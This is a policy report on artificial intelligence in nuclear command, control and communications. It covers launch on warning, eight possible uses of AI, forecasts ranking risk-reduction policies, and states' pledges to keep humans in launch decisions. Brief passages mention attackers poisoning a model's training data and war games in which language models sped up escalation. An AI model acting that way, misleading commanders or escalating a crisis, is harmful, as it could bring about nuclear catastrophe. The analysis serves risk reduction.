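# Policy priorities for reducing the nuclear risks of AI and using its benefits

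## Where AI touches nuclear weapons and how it changes the risk

Nine states possess nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only the first five as "nuclear-weapon states"; the term "nuclear-armed states" covers all nine. Each has people, sensors, networks and procedures for detecting an attack, deciding on nuclear use and passing the order to its forces. Specialists call this system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human perception or judgment, such as picking out a missile in sensor data or summarising reports. Armed forces already use AI in some parts of NC3 and are considering it for others.

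The question is pressing now partly because the United States is modernising its nuclear arsenal. Updating NC3 is a major part of that work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which records a roundtable of more than 60 people from government, research, industry and philanthropy. The report also cites a projected cost of nearly $1 trillion over ten years to operate, sustain and modernise American nuclear forces. Meanwhile, legal limits on the weapons are disappearing. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) mostly blames Russia for this and projects that China will go from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035.

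### Deterrence and launch on warning

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat that an attacker will suffer nuclear retaliation too destructive for the attack to be worth it. The threat is believable only if the victim could still retaliate after being attacked. States protect this ability, called second-strike capability, by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks, burying them in hardened silos or building more of them.

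Missile silos are in known locations, so a state that fears losing its silo-based missiles may plan to fire them while the enemy's warheads are still in the air, on the evidence of its sensors alone. This posture is called launch on warning. American officials tend to call it "launch under attack", a term that Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) consider misleading, because the missiles would leave before any attacking warhead had exploded. Their paper, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, notes that the United States keeps this option for its land-based missiles, that outside analysts describe Russia's posture in similar terms, and that Washington has claimed China may be moving the same way. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, said in 2020 that China could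 retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed.

Launch on warning matters for AI because a false alarm could lead a state to fire its nuclear weapons, which would not happen if it waited for the first explosion. The state's safety therefore depends on the reliability of its early warning system, the satellites, radars and software that detect and report a possible missile attack.

SIPRI uses "strategic stability" for a situation in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. AI can undermine strategic stability even when it makes no technical errors, if it leads a state to doubt that its forces would survive an attack.

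### From sensor to order

Governments keep the details of NC3 secret, and the meaning of the term varies by country. In China it refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while in the United States it covers a much wider set of infrastructure. The American sequence is the best known and runs roughly as follows.

1. Detection. Satellites with infrared sensors register the heat of a missile's engines, and radars pick up the missile later in its flight.
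2. Assessment. Operators judge whether the signals mean a real attack, how large it is and where it is heading. The United States looks for agreement among several independent sensors, so that a fault in one is less likely to pass for an attack.
3. Conference. Senior officers report to the president and set out the options. Most of these exist in advance: Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, works with the other combatant commands to nominate and vet targets, and the Secretary of Defense approves the plans.
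4. Decision. Only the president can order nuclear use. A binder, the Nuclear Decision Handbook or "Black Book", holds reference material for the purpose. In India the power lies with the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority, which an executive council advises.
5. Transmission. Command centres confirm that the order is the president's and send it out as an Emergency Action Message, by landline or radio.
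6. Launch. Crews verify the message and carry it out. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile in flight.

All of this has to happen in very little time. A Cold War intercontinental missile took under 30 minutes to reach its target, according to the political scientist Nathan Orlando, whose journal article RTVI summarises in Russian in *Американский Think Tank*. Missiles from a neighbour or from a submarine near the coast arrive sooner. Orlando adds that hypersonic delivery and radar evasion could cut the time for a decision to three minutes. No nuclear-armed state normally faces this worst case, but the possibility explains why planners find fast software attractive.

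### Eight uses of AI

Participants in the Federation's roundtable sorted the possible uses of AI into eight groups. The table shows how each group relates to the steps above. The ratings come partly from the participants and partly from a background paper that Austin Long wrote for the event. Long is a nuclear policy scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who previously worked on strategic stability for the US Joint Staff.

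| Use | Step it affects | What AI would do | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | None directly; it shapes the weapons | Simulate explosions, ageing and safety | Lower |
| Situation monitoring | Detection, assessment | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data; warn of launches | Disputed |
| Decision-making | Conference, decision | Support the conference; advise the president or other commanders | Up to extreme |
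| Planning | Preparation; conference, if leaders want new options | Draft and check war plans and target lists | Fairly low |
| Communications | Transmission, and the links between all steps | Route messages; rebuild broken connections | Low |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | All, in the background | Monitor equipment and predict faults | Low |
| Force management | Preparation | Help with training, logistics and readiness | Low |
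| Force direction | Transmission, launch | Anything from helping an order get through to launching without one | Low to extreme |

Participants disagree about the second row. Long expects that adding AI to American early warning would bring only a modest risk of false alarms compared with the semi-automated system in use today. Others thought that using AI to merge data from warning sites could make an accidental error more likely. Long gives no false-alarm rate for either the current system or a new one, so his comparison is an expert's judgment.

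The groups are also broad enough to hide large differences. Decision support, for example, is software that summarises information, assesses a situation or proposes options to the people who decide. Long starts with the Black Book on paper and changes it in small steps. The same pages are put on a tablet, then linked to databases. Next, the software offers information that the president seems to be looking for but has not asked for. Finally, it recommends courses of action, with arguments for and against. Long finds each step potentially reasonable but thinks each probably makes the tool more dangerous. A government that approved "decision support" as a category would have approved everything from the pages on a tablet to the software that recommends courses of action.

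Force direction covers an equally wide range of uses. If a missile fails at launch, AI could find another for the same target, check whether reassigning it would leave a different target uncovered, and estimate whether the swap is worthwhile. Long thinks this might let a state keep fewer weapons. But he ranks software that can autonomously redesign an attack while it is under way among the riskiest uses, even if the software must first receive presidential authentication, as a human operator would.

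A low-risk use of AI can also cause problems later. Planning software that quickly produces new strike options is fairly harmless in peacetime, but in a crisis it could give the president more options than the conference has time to examine.

### Rules, trained models and language models

Three different kinds of software go by the name of AI in this debate, and they fail in different ways.

Rule-based automation follows rules that its designers wrote in advance. The best-known nuclear example is the Soviet system Perimetr, which Western writers also call Perimeter or Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system watched for signs of a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it then could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer on duty. Long stresses that the leaders did not need to take any further action, which is consistent with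 this description because the officer was still part of the sequence. Engineers can read and check the rules of such a system, but it is weak in situations that its designers did not foresee.

Engineers train a narrow machine learning model on past cases of one well-defined task, and the model then classifies new ones. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software of this kind to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. The method suits early warning fairly well because the United States has a long record of observed launches to train models on. An attack unlike anything in that record is harder to classify, and operators may be unable to tell why the model classified it as it did.

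Large language models learn from huge quantities of text and can answer questions on almost any subject. That makes them candidates for the conference and the decision, where the work consists of summarising, comparing and advising. There have been few nuclear crises, however, so there is almost no historical data on them to train on. Su and colleagues argue that this shortage pushes developers towards language models, and they cite several studies and war games in which such models showed the potential to speed up decisions and contribute to escalation. These results don't establish how officers would treat a model's advice in a real crisis, but they are a reason not to trust a language model just because a missile classifier, which is also called "AI", has earned confidence.

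### Three routes to greater risk

SIPRI researchers distinguish three ways AI could make nuclear use more likely. Only one of them involves putting AI into a state's own command system.

AI inside NC3 can mislead the people who rely on it. It may report an attack that is not happening, as the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system did in 1983, or miss a real one. The fear of missing a stealthy strike can push a state to automate further and faster. Because the reasoning of many models is opaque, errors may go unnoticed, including those caused by an attacker who corrupted the training data long before any crisis. Su and colleagues also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. A president may thus keep full legal authority over the decision to use nuclear weapons while software largely determines what he or she believes.

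AI can also threaten a state's ability to retaliate. Better analysis of sensor data could help an attacker find submarines and mobile missiles that now survive by hiding. Chinese scholars have written about this danger since at least 2018, and a British parliamentary committee raised it in 2023. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States cited the same concern about American submarines to argue for missiles on trucks. These are forecasts, and the Livermore report is making the case for a weapon. But suspicion that its forces have become vulnerable is enough for a state to add silos, disperse its missiles or adopt launch on warning, and any of these can alarm its rivals. A promise to keep people in charge of the launch decision does not address this problem, because those people would still fear losing their weapons.

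The third route is through non-nuclear weapons. Cyber operations, anti-satellite weapons, drones and precise conventional missiles can all damage the sensors and communications that nuclear forces depend on, and AI can make them more effective. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which Su and colleagues describe as having AI-based guidance and target recognition, at an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile was nuclear, though he had an interest in making the danger sound acute. It is hard to establish how much AI contributed to either set of strikes. But the strikes show that conventional weapons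 already reach nuclear-related targets, and that a state without nuclear weapons, such as Ukraine, can carry out such attacks. Rules agreed only among the nine nuclear-armed states would not bind such a state.

AI could also lower nuclear risk, for example by filtering out false missile tracks, spotting faulty sensors, predicting equipment failures, finding weak points in networks before an attacker does, or helping to check whether states keep their commitments.

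### What is publicly known of present use

AI is spreading through the systems around nuclear weapons, but no public evidence places it in any state's launch decision. Two published accounts of how far AI has spread appear to conflict, but both can be true. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described the integration of AI into nuclear systems as under way. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

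The United States uses automated tools at two points near the nuclear sequence. Early-warning software processes infrared and radar data with a high degree of automation, and human operators interpret the results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for the first pass through satellite images, which then inform much American targeting, both nuclear and non-nuclear. This second use is easy to overlook because it is several steps removed from any weapon.

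Other American work is at an earlier stage. Northrop Grumman's tracking software was in development in 2024. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for a system to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi does not treat it as a working part of early warning. Scharre and Depp mention progress on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" military and faster adoption generally, which is evidence of pressure to adopt AI but not of any particular nuclear use. That pressure has not always come from nuclear specialists in government. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under President Biden, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that they wondered why they should take up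 AI when they had so many other problems.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on contracts, government documents and commanders' remarks to suggest that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable an enemy's missiles before they are launched. This is plausible, given how heavily American forces relied on AI for intelligence and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. But contracts and remarks cannot show that an armed force has put such a system into service against nuclear weapons, because they only show what it wants to buy.

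China is building a layered early-warning network of satellites, over-the-horizon radars and radars that can detect stealth aircraft. As of October 2025, Su and colleagues had found no direct link between AI and these efforts. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Lora Saalman, one of Su's co-authors, wrote in February 2026 that both China and the United States showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. These signs do not confirm that either country has deployed AI in this way.

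Chinese officials have spoken about AI in war without describing their nuclear systems. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes on Iran. Later that month, after President Xi Jinping met President Trump, the Chinese government affirmed in its account that "AI must be kept under human control", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). That statement covers AI in general, but China and the United States had already stated in November 2024 that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

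The evidence on Russia is the thinnest of the three. Perimetr shows that Moscow was once willing to automate part of a nuclear response, but the system predates modern machine learning and reveals little about current plans. In October 2025 Su and colleagues found no clear official Russian position on AI and nuclear weapons, although Western studies reported broad agreement among Russian experts that people should stay at the centre of decisions on nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz raise the possibility that Russia might automate nuclear use to make its threats more believable. In a survey experiment, they tested how British members of parliament and the public would react to such a threat during a Russian invasion of Estonia, but the study offers no evidence that Russia is preparing one.

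## How to rank the measures

No single measure addresses all the ways AI can raise nuclear risk. Governments and funders have limited money, staff and diplomatic influence, so they have to compare measures as different as a software test, a hotline between leaders and a treaty.

Broad categories such as "decision support" hide large differences in risk, so a measure has to be specific before anyone can rank it. The Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 roundtable ended with advice to name the nuclear function, the system and the role left to people before judging the risk.

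### Six criteria

Once a measure is specific, six questions help to place it.

1. How much of the risk would it remove if the states concerned adopted it in full?
2. How likely are they to adopt it?
3. Can one state do it alone?
4. What does it cost in money, expert staff and negotiating time?
5. Can other states check that it has happened?
6. What benefits does it give up?

A measure's effect and its chance of adoption need to be considered together, because even a powerful measure removes no risk if nobody adopts it. A treaty that would halve the risk but has a 2% chance of adoption would reduce the risk by 1% on average, the same as a procedure that would remove 5% of the risk and has a 20% chance of adoption.

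However, the chance of adoption should count differently depending on who is ranking the measures. A foundation has to account for governments' reluctance and should ask how much its money would reduce it. A government that can order a measure on its own authority has no reason to rank it lower because forecasters doubt that the government will act.

A state can start at once on a measure it can take alone, and the measure may do some good even if no other state follows. Many agreements achieve little until every important party has joined. Acting alone still isn't always easy, since a measure may face opposition at home.

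Verification matters more for some measures than for others. If a state reviews its own systems and repairs a faulty sensor, the risk falls whether or not its rivals believe the review took place. But much of the value of a promise not to use AI to hunt for a rival's submarines comes from reassuring the rival, which needs a reason to believe the promise.

People debating dangers can easily forget the last question. Software that filters out false missile tracks could prevent a mistaken launch, so banning all AI from early warning would remove a safeguard along with a hazard. Some measures can also weaken deterrence. A state that slows its own launch procedure gains time to catch a false alarm, but its officials may fear that an enemy will see the delay as an opportunity to attack.

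No formula combines the six. Forecasters have put numbers on the first two, and the other four mostly call for judgment.

### The forecasts of 2024

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) provides detailed numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network published the study in October 2024. Its participants were 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The experts needed five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on the questions.

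In the first round, from March to May 2024, participants estimated the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. Estimates varied widely within each group, with the middle half of the experts ranging from 1% to 18.5%.

The second round, on policies, ran from June to August 2024 and was completed by 109 experts and 39 superforecasters. Participants estimated the risk again, assuming that states had carried out a given policy. They were to count only the policy's own effects and ignore any improvement in relations that an agreement might signal. They then estimated the chance that states would carry out the policy, on a timetable that implied a decision within three years. Finally, they repeated that estimate assuming that a non-profit had received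 $500 million to get the policy adopted.

Everyone answered on the same six general policies. The table gives the medians, with the chance of adoption after the $500 million in brackets.

| Policy | States that must act | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | All nine nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% (25%) | 10% (18%) |
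| Fail-safe reviews | All nine | 20% | 10% | 15% (30%) | 7% (10%) |
| AI risk framework and moratorium | The five nuclear-weapon states | 20% | 7% | 20% (30%) | 9% (12%) |
| Ratifying the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | All nine | 10% | 5% | 6.5% (10%) | 5% (7%) |
| Ending the US president's sole authority to order nuclear use | United States | 10% | 3% | 10% (20%) | 4% (5%) |
| Signing a treaty to stop producing nuclear material for weapons | The five, India and Pakistan | 9% | 3% | 5% (6.5%) | 5% (9%) |

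The network would let leaders communicate securely, two at a time or all together. In a fail-safe review, each government searches its own systems for ways that nuclear weapons could be used by accident or mistake. The third policy, the only one of the six that mentions AI, has two parts. The five states would jointly write a framework for assessing the risks of AI models in NC3 and agree not to use high-risk models there. Participants judged the two parts as a package, so the effect of each part can't be separated in the figures.

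The two groups disagree most about this AI policy, which the median expert thought almost three times as effective as the median superforecaster did. Their views on accidents may explain part of the gap. Experts gave a 1.3% chance that, by 2030, some state would detonate a nuclear weapon because it wrongly believed it was under attack, while superforecasters gave 0.1%. Someone who thinks such mistakes are very rare will expect an AI moratorium or a fail-safe review to prevent fewer of them.

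The policy on the president's sole authority is a useful test of the third criterion. The United States could adopt it alone, yet experts thought it less likely to be adopted than a network that needs nine governments. It was also the only one of the six measures that any participants expected to raise the risk on its own. The 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters who expected this argued that it would slow the United States in a crisis and make its deterrent less credible.

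The median expert expected all six policies together to halve the risk, and the median superforecaster expected them to cut it by 42%. If the effects experts expected from each policy alone compounded, the cut would be about 65%. Experts therefore seem to think the policies' effects partly overlap, so a government that has adopted two or three of them should expect less from the next one than it would achieve alone.

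Smaller groups judged policies for particular rivalries. Ten experts on China and the United States thought that regular high-level nuclear dialogue between the two would cut the risk by 25%, with a 45% chance of adoption. Twenty-five experts thought that a successor to New START would cut it by 20%, with a 20% chance of adoption. The dialogue looks better than any measure in the table, but its estimates come from ten people who had chosen that subject. Williams and colleagues urge caution in comparing these results across rivalries.

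The study covers nuclear risk as a whole, so it can't show how much of that risk comes from AI. Its participants also answered before India's missile strikes on Pakistan, the expiry of New START and the war with Iran. They forecast whether measures would be adopted by about mid-2027, and most of that period has passed.

The sample also leans towards the United States, Western Europe and South Asia, and towards universities and think tanks. Very few participants came from Eastern Europe or East Asia, so the forecasts of what Russia, China or North Korea would agree to are weaker than the rest. The listed policies mostly involve restraint, but some experts think that stronger arsenals would reduce the risk more. The evidence that good forecasters beat chance comes mostly from questions that resolve within six months, while these forecasts cover two decades.

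### A worked example

Multiplying a policy's effect by its chance of adoption gives the share of the total risk that it removes on average. By the experts' estimates, the AI policy ranks first at 4% (0.20 × 0.20), slightly ahead of the crisis network at 3.75% (0.25 × 0.15) and fail-safe reviews at 3% (0.20 × 0.15), because the experts thought it more likely to be adopted. The remaining three policies reach 1% at most.

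| | Crisis network | Fail-safe reviews | AI framework and moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, no new money | 3.75% | 3% | 4% |
| Experts, with $500 million | 6.25% | 6% | 6% |
| Added by the money | 2.5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| Superforecasters, no new money | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.63% |
| Superforecasters, with $500 million | 2.7% | 1% | 0.84% |
| Added by the money | 1.2 points | 0.3 points | 0.21 points |

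These figures are shares of the risk, so the absolute amounts are smaller. The median expert puts the risk by 2045 at 5%, and 3.75% of that is about 0.19 percentage points.

On the experts' figures, the top policy depends on what is being compared. The AI policy is worth slightly more than the others as things stand, while the network is worth most if the $500 million is spent. But a funder should look at how much value the money adds, and there fail-safe reviews come first, because experts expected the money to double their chance of adoption. On the superforecasters' figures, the network comes first in all three comparisons.

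These products are unreliable because multiplying two medians may give a figure that does not match any expert's opinion. For example, multiplying a 5% risk by a 25% cut gives a reduction of 1.25 percentage points for the network. When Williams and colleagues instead took the median of the experts' individual reductions, they got 0.85 points. For fail-safe reviews, the product is 1 point and the median of the individual reductions is 0.5.

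This problem is enough to overturn the result for funders. The medians suggest that the money would double the chance that fail-safe reviews are adopted, from 15% to 30%. But the study also asked how many times likelier each expert thought the money would make adoption, and the median answer was only 1.5 for reviews, 1.4 for the network and 1.5 for the AI policy. With these multipliers, the money adds 1.5 points through reviews, 1.5 through the network and 2 through the AI policy, so reviews lose their lead even though the estimates come from the same experts.

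The spread of opinion is also far larger than the gaps between the policies. The middle half of the experts put the effect of the network at 10% to 51%, and its chance of adoption at 5% to 30%. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.5% and the high ends about 15%, so the difference between 3.75% and 4% is too small to rank one policy above another.

The multiplication also assumes that a policy works equally well whatever leads states to adopt it, which is doubtful. If nine rival states can agree on a shared network, they are probably on better terms than they are now and may need it less. A network they set up in a hurry after a frightening crisis might be worth more than the forecasts suggest.

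Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. Their threshold is 10 million deaths, but a nuclear war could kill many more, and much of any policy's value may lie in preventing those larger wars. The $500 million is also a group's budget for trying to get a policy adopted, not the price of building a network or carrying out a review.

The participants' own rankings are a better guide than the multiplication. Each participant ranked nine policies, the six general ones and three for a particular rivalry, by where they would like the $500 million to go. They were asked to consider each policy's effect, its chance of adoption and the difference the money would make. Among experts, 70% put the crisis network in their top three, 61% fail-safe reviews and 52% the AI policy. Superforecasters gave the same order, with 77%, 62% and 46%. When experts ranked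 the policies by what they would most like to see happen, regardless of funding, the AI policy fell to fourth of the six general ones, behind the test ban. So the network and the reviews have a real lead in this study, and the AI policy loses the narrow lead it had in the multiplication.

The figures for fail-safe reviews also need adjusting for a single government, because participants judged a policy in which all nine nuclear-armed states hold reviews. Those who doubted that this would happen pointed to countries such as North Korea and Israel. A state that reviews only its own systems would not have to wait for the others and would presumably gain part of the 20%, but the study gives no figure for that part.

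### What American practitioners thought in 2026

A newer survey deals with AI directly, but it collects opinions about risks and remedies and doesn't estimate how much each remedy would reduce nuclear risk. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers that 111 people gave the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these people, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

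IST invited people through its professional networks and other participants' suggestions, so those who already worry about AI are probably over-represented. All participants live in the United States. The results show what a well-informed group of Americans would support. This helps in estimating the chance of adoption in Washington, but hardly at all elsewhere.

The whole sample ranked the risks of military AI, nuclear or not. The top concern was AI that speeds up operations so much that human commanders can't keep up, which 62% placed among their three greatest concerns. Weapons that kill without human authorisation ranked second, followed by the danger that an adversary's AI would erode American superiority. Unintended escalation through a system failure ranked lower. This ranking supports prioritising measures that protect time for decisions, although fear of losing superiority can also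 push a government to adopt AI faster.

When asked where to draw red lines, 96% of respondents said that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 89% said that AI should not control NC3 autonomously, and 70% would forbid AI to start military actions that could lead to escalation between states. The agreement on the first rule makes it easy to adopt but doesn't show that it would remove much risk, since no state is known to have handed that decision to AI.

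Only 42 people, mostly specialists in defence or in weapons of mass destruction, answered the section on nuclear weapons. Half were concerned about integrating current and near-term AI into NC3, 21% saw it as positive, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. The risks they most often put in their top three were erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations and automation bias under time pressure (62% each), followed by models whose reasoning people can't follow (52%). They trusted current AI with some protective functions in a nuclear crisis but not with command authority. Almost none thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that a shortage of capable staff may hold back even measures the US could take alone.

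In their written answers, some of these specialists worried that a weaker nuclear-armed state might build an automatic retaliation system with AI, and that the system would malfunction. The AI moratorium in the 2024 study would not prevent this, because it covers only the five nuclear-weapon states.

The specialists could choose more than one way for arms control to deal with AI in nuclear systems. Of those who answered, 72% chose confidence-building measures specific to AI, such as sharing information about its use in NC3, 62% chose prohibitions on particular uses, and 59% chose using AI to help verify treaties. Informal norms on their own had 26% support, and 5% wanted to keep AI out of arms control altogether. About 40 people answered, so the gap between 62% and 59% is one person, and the only clear result is the low support for informal norms.

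The full sample also rated ways of preventing AI catastrophes of every kind. Testing and evaluating models ranked first. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 79% rated it effective in one place and 74% in another, but both figures are far above the 44% for international coordination. Yet 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. The Institute for Security and Technology notes this mixture of doubt about diplomacy and eagerness for confidence-building measures in its summary of the survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

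People can want an agreement and still expect it to be weak, just as experts in 2024 wanted the test ban ratified but gave it a 6.5% chance. But popularity is a poor measure of priority, and anyone who cites the 61% as a reason to put treaties first should also cite the 44%.

### How the published lists compare

Lists of recommended measures look like a short cut, but most of them don't rank anything. The Federation of American Scientists numbers its five options from one to five and calls them a "menu" for discussion, which no participant in its roundtable necessarily endorses. The options are:

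- explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions and in the use of nuclear forces
- a special testing regime for AI in nuclear-related systems
- a preference for lower-risk uses, with barriers against function creep, the gradual use of a tool approved for a minor task in a more dangerous one
- regular exchange between government, AI developers, the military and outside experts
- step-by-step work on norms and confidence-building measures

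The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls fail-safe reviews "critical" in the title of its September 2026 article. That is a strong recommendation, but it doesn't rank the reviews against other measures. The IST survey ranks risks and counts supporters. Only the 2024 study had people rank the measures against each other and estimate what each would achieve.

The table sets the Federation's menu beside the two surveys.

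| Measure | Federation of American Scientists | Williams and colleagues, six general policies | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide on nuclear use | Included | Absent | 96% in favour |
| Limits on particular uses of AI in NC3 | Included | Included, for five states | 62% of nuclear specialists in favour |
| Testing of AI systems | Included | Only as part of a shared risk framework | Rated most effective, for AI risks in general |
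| Fail-safe reviews | Not a separate option | Included | No figure |
| Crisis communications network | Not a separate option | Included | No figure |
| Confidence-building measures on AI | Included | Absent | 72% of nuclear specialists in favour |
| AI to help verify treaties | Included among lower-risk uses | Absent | 59% of nuclear specialists in favour |
| Limits on AI that tracks other states' nuclear forces | Absent | Absent | No figure |

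All three support some limit on what AI may do in nuclear command, but they disagree about the measures that have little to do with AI. The Federation's menu does not list the crisis network or the fail-safe reviews, which came out best in 2024, as separate options. This is probably because the Federation asked how to govern AI around nuclear weapons, while Williams and colleagues asked how to prevent nuclear war. A leader who receives a false warning needs a way to call the other side whether the error came from a language model or a broken radar, and a list that starts from AI can easily leave this out.

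The gap in the bottom row is more serious. The Federation's participants discussed the threat that AI poses to hidden nuclear forces, but no option on its menu addresses that threat. In 2024 the median participant didn't expect the risk of catastrophe to change if submarines became easier to detect, which may help explain why there are few proposals on the subject. A measure's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence that it would achieve little.

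Agreement between the lists is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded both the Federation's roundtable and the IST survey. The Forecasting Research Institute helped develop the IST questions, and Bridget Williams, the lead author of the 2024 study, also co-wrote the 2026 one. These links don't make the findings wrong, but they mean the three sources aren't independent.

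For most of the measures that concern AI, no one has published an estimate as detailed as those for the network and the reviews, so a ranking has to rest on how each measure works and how it fails. The measures below are not in order of rank, but run roughly from those one state can take alone to those that need several states.

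## Keeping the decision to launch with people

A government can promise on its own that people will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. All five nuclear-weapon states have made some such promise, but the promises cover different things and few have any legal force. Their value therefore depends on their exact wording and on what each government does to carry them out.

### What states have promised

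In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper called *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* to a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers telling leaders what is happening, and "executing" covers carrying out their order, so the promise applies to much more than the decision itself. However, the promise is only political, and the paper does not mention AI. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States similarly promised to keep a human "in the loop" for ending nuclear use as well as starting it.

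Washington then tried to win wider support for these words. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, by Kimball (2026), who directs the US-based Arms Control Association, reports that the first draft of the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in 2023, asked governments to adopt almost the same sentence. The current version leaves it out. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons had objected in private because they feared that a rule about human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Objections from opponents of nuclear weapons therefore led to the sentence's removal, and nobody is on record as having defended automated launch.

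On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement is narrower than the 2022 promise because it does not cover informing the decision or executing it. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts of the meeting was a win, but that he would not call it an agreement.

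Only the American commitment is in national law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the president's decisions are carried out. Vaddi thinks this goes further than the earlier statements, because it suggests that a commander to whom the president had delegated a decision would also have to act in person. Because the policy is in law, it outlasts a change of president, but it is harder to enforce than a ban. Members of Congress proposed such a ban in 2023, in a bill that would have forbidden federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system.

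Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has the widest scope. The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Although it uses the word "demands", the resolution is not binding.

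The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States therefore opposed a resolution that cites their own promises. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports the US delegation's warning that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to a "global governance regime" for the technology. The United States may have objected more to a UN role than to human control, and its vote is poor evidence that it wants to automate launch.

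Kimball quotes the latest statements, from national reports to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. In May, Russia reported that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" and called this approach an "immutable constant". This wording could also describe a system in which people play a decisive role by setting the rules in advance. The United States promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". It left out the words "all actions critical to", which appear in the 2022 review. The omission may have been made only for brevity, but keeping one person in the loop could satisfy the shorter promise, while the earlier one covered every critical action.

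| Commitment | States | What people must control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, July 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Political statement |
| Draft Political Declaration, 2023 | Proposed by the United States | The same | Dropped from the later version |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching sentences in two accounts of a meeting |
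| Defence authorisation act, fiscal year 2025 | United States | Execution of the president's decisions | Statement of policy in national law |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Non-binding resolution |
| Report to the treaty conference, 2026 | Russia | A "decisive role" in the nuclear field | Political statement |
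| Report to the treaty conference, 2026 | United States | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Political statement |

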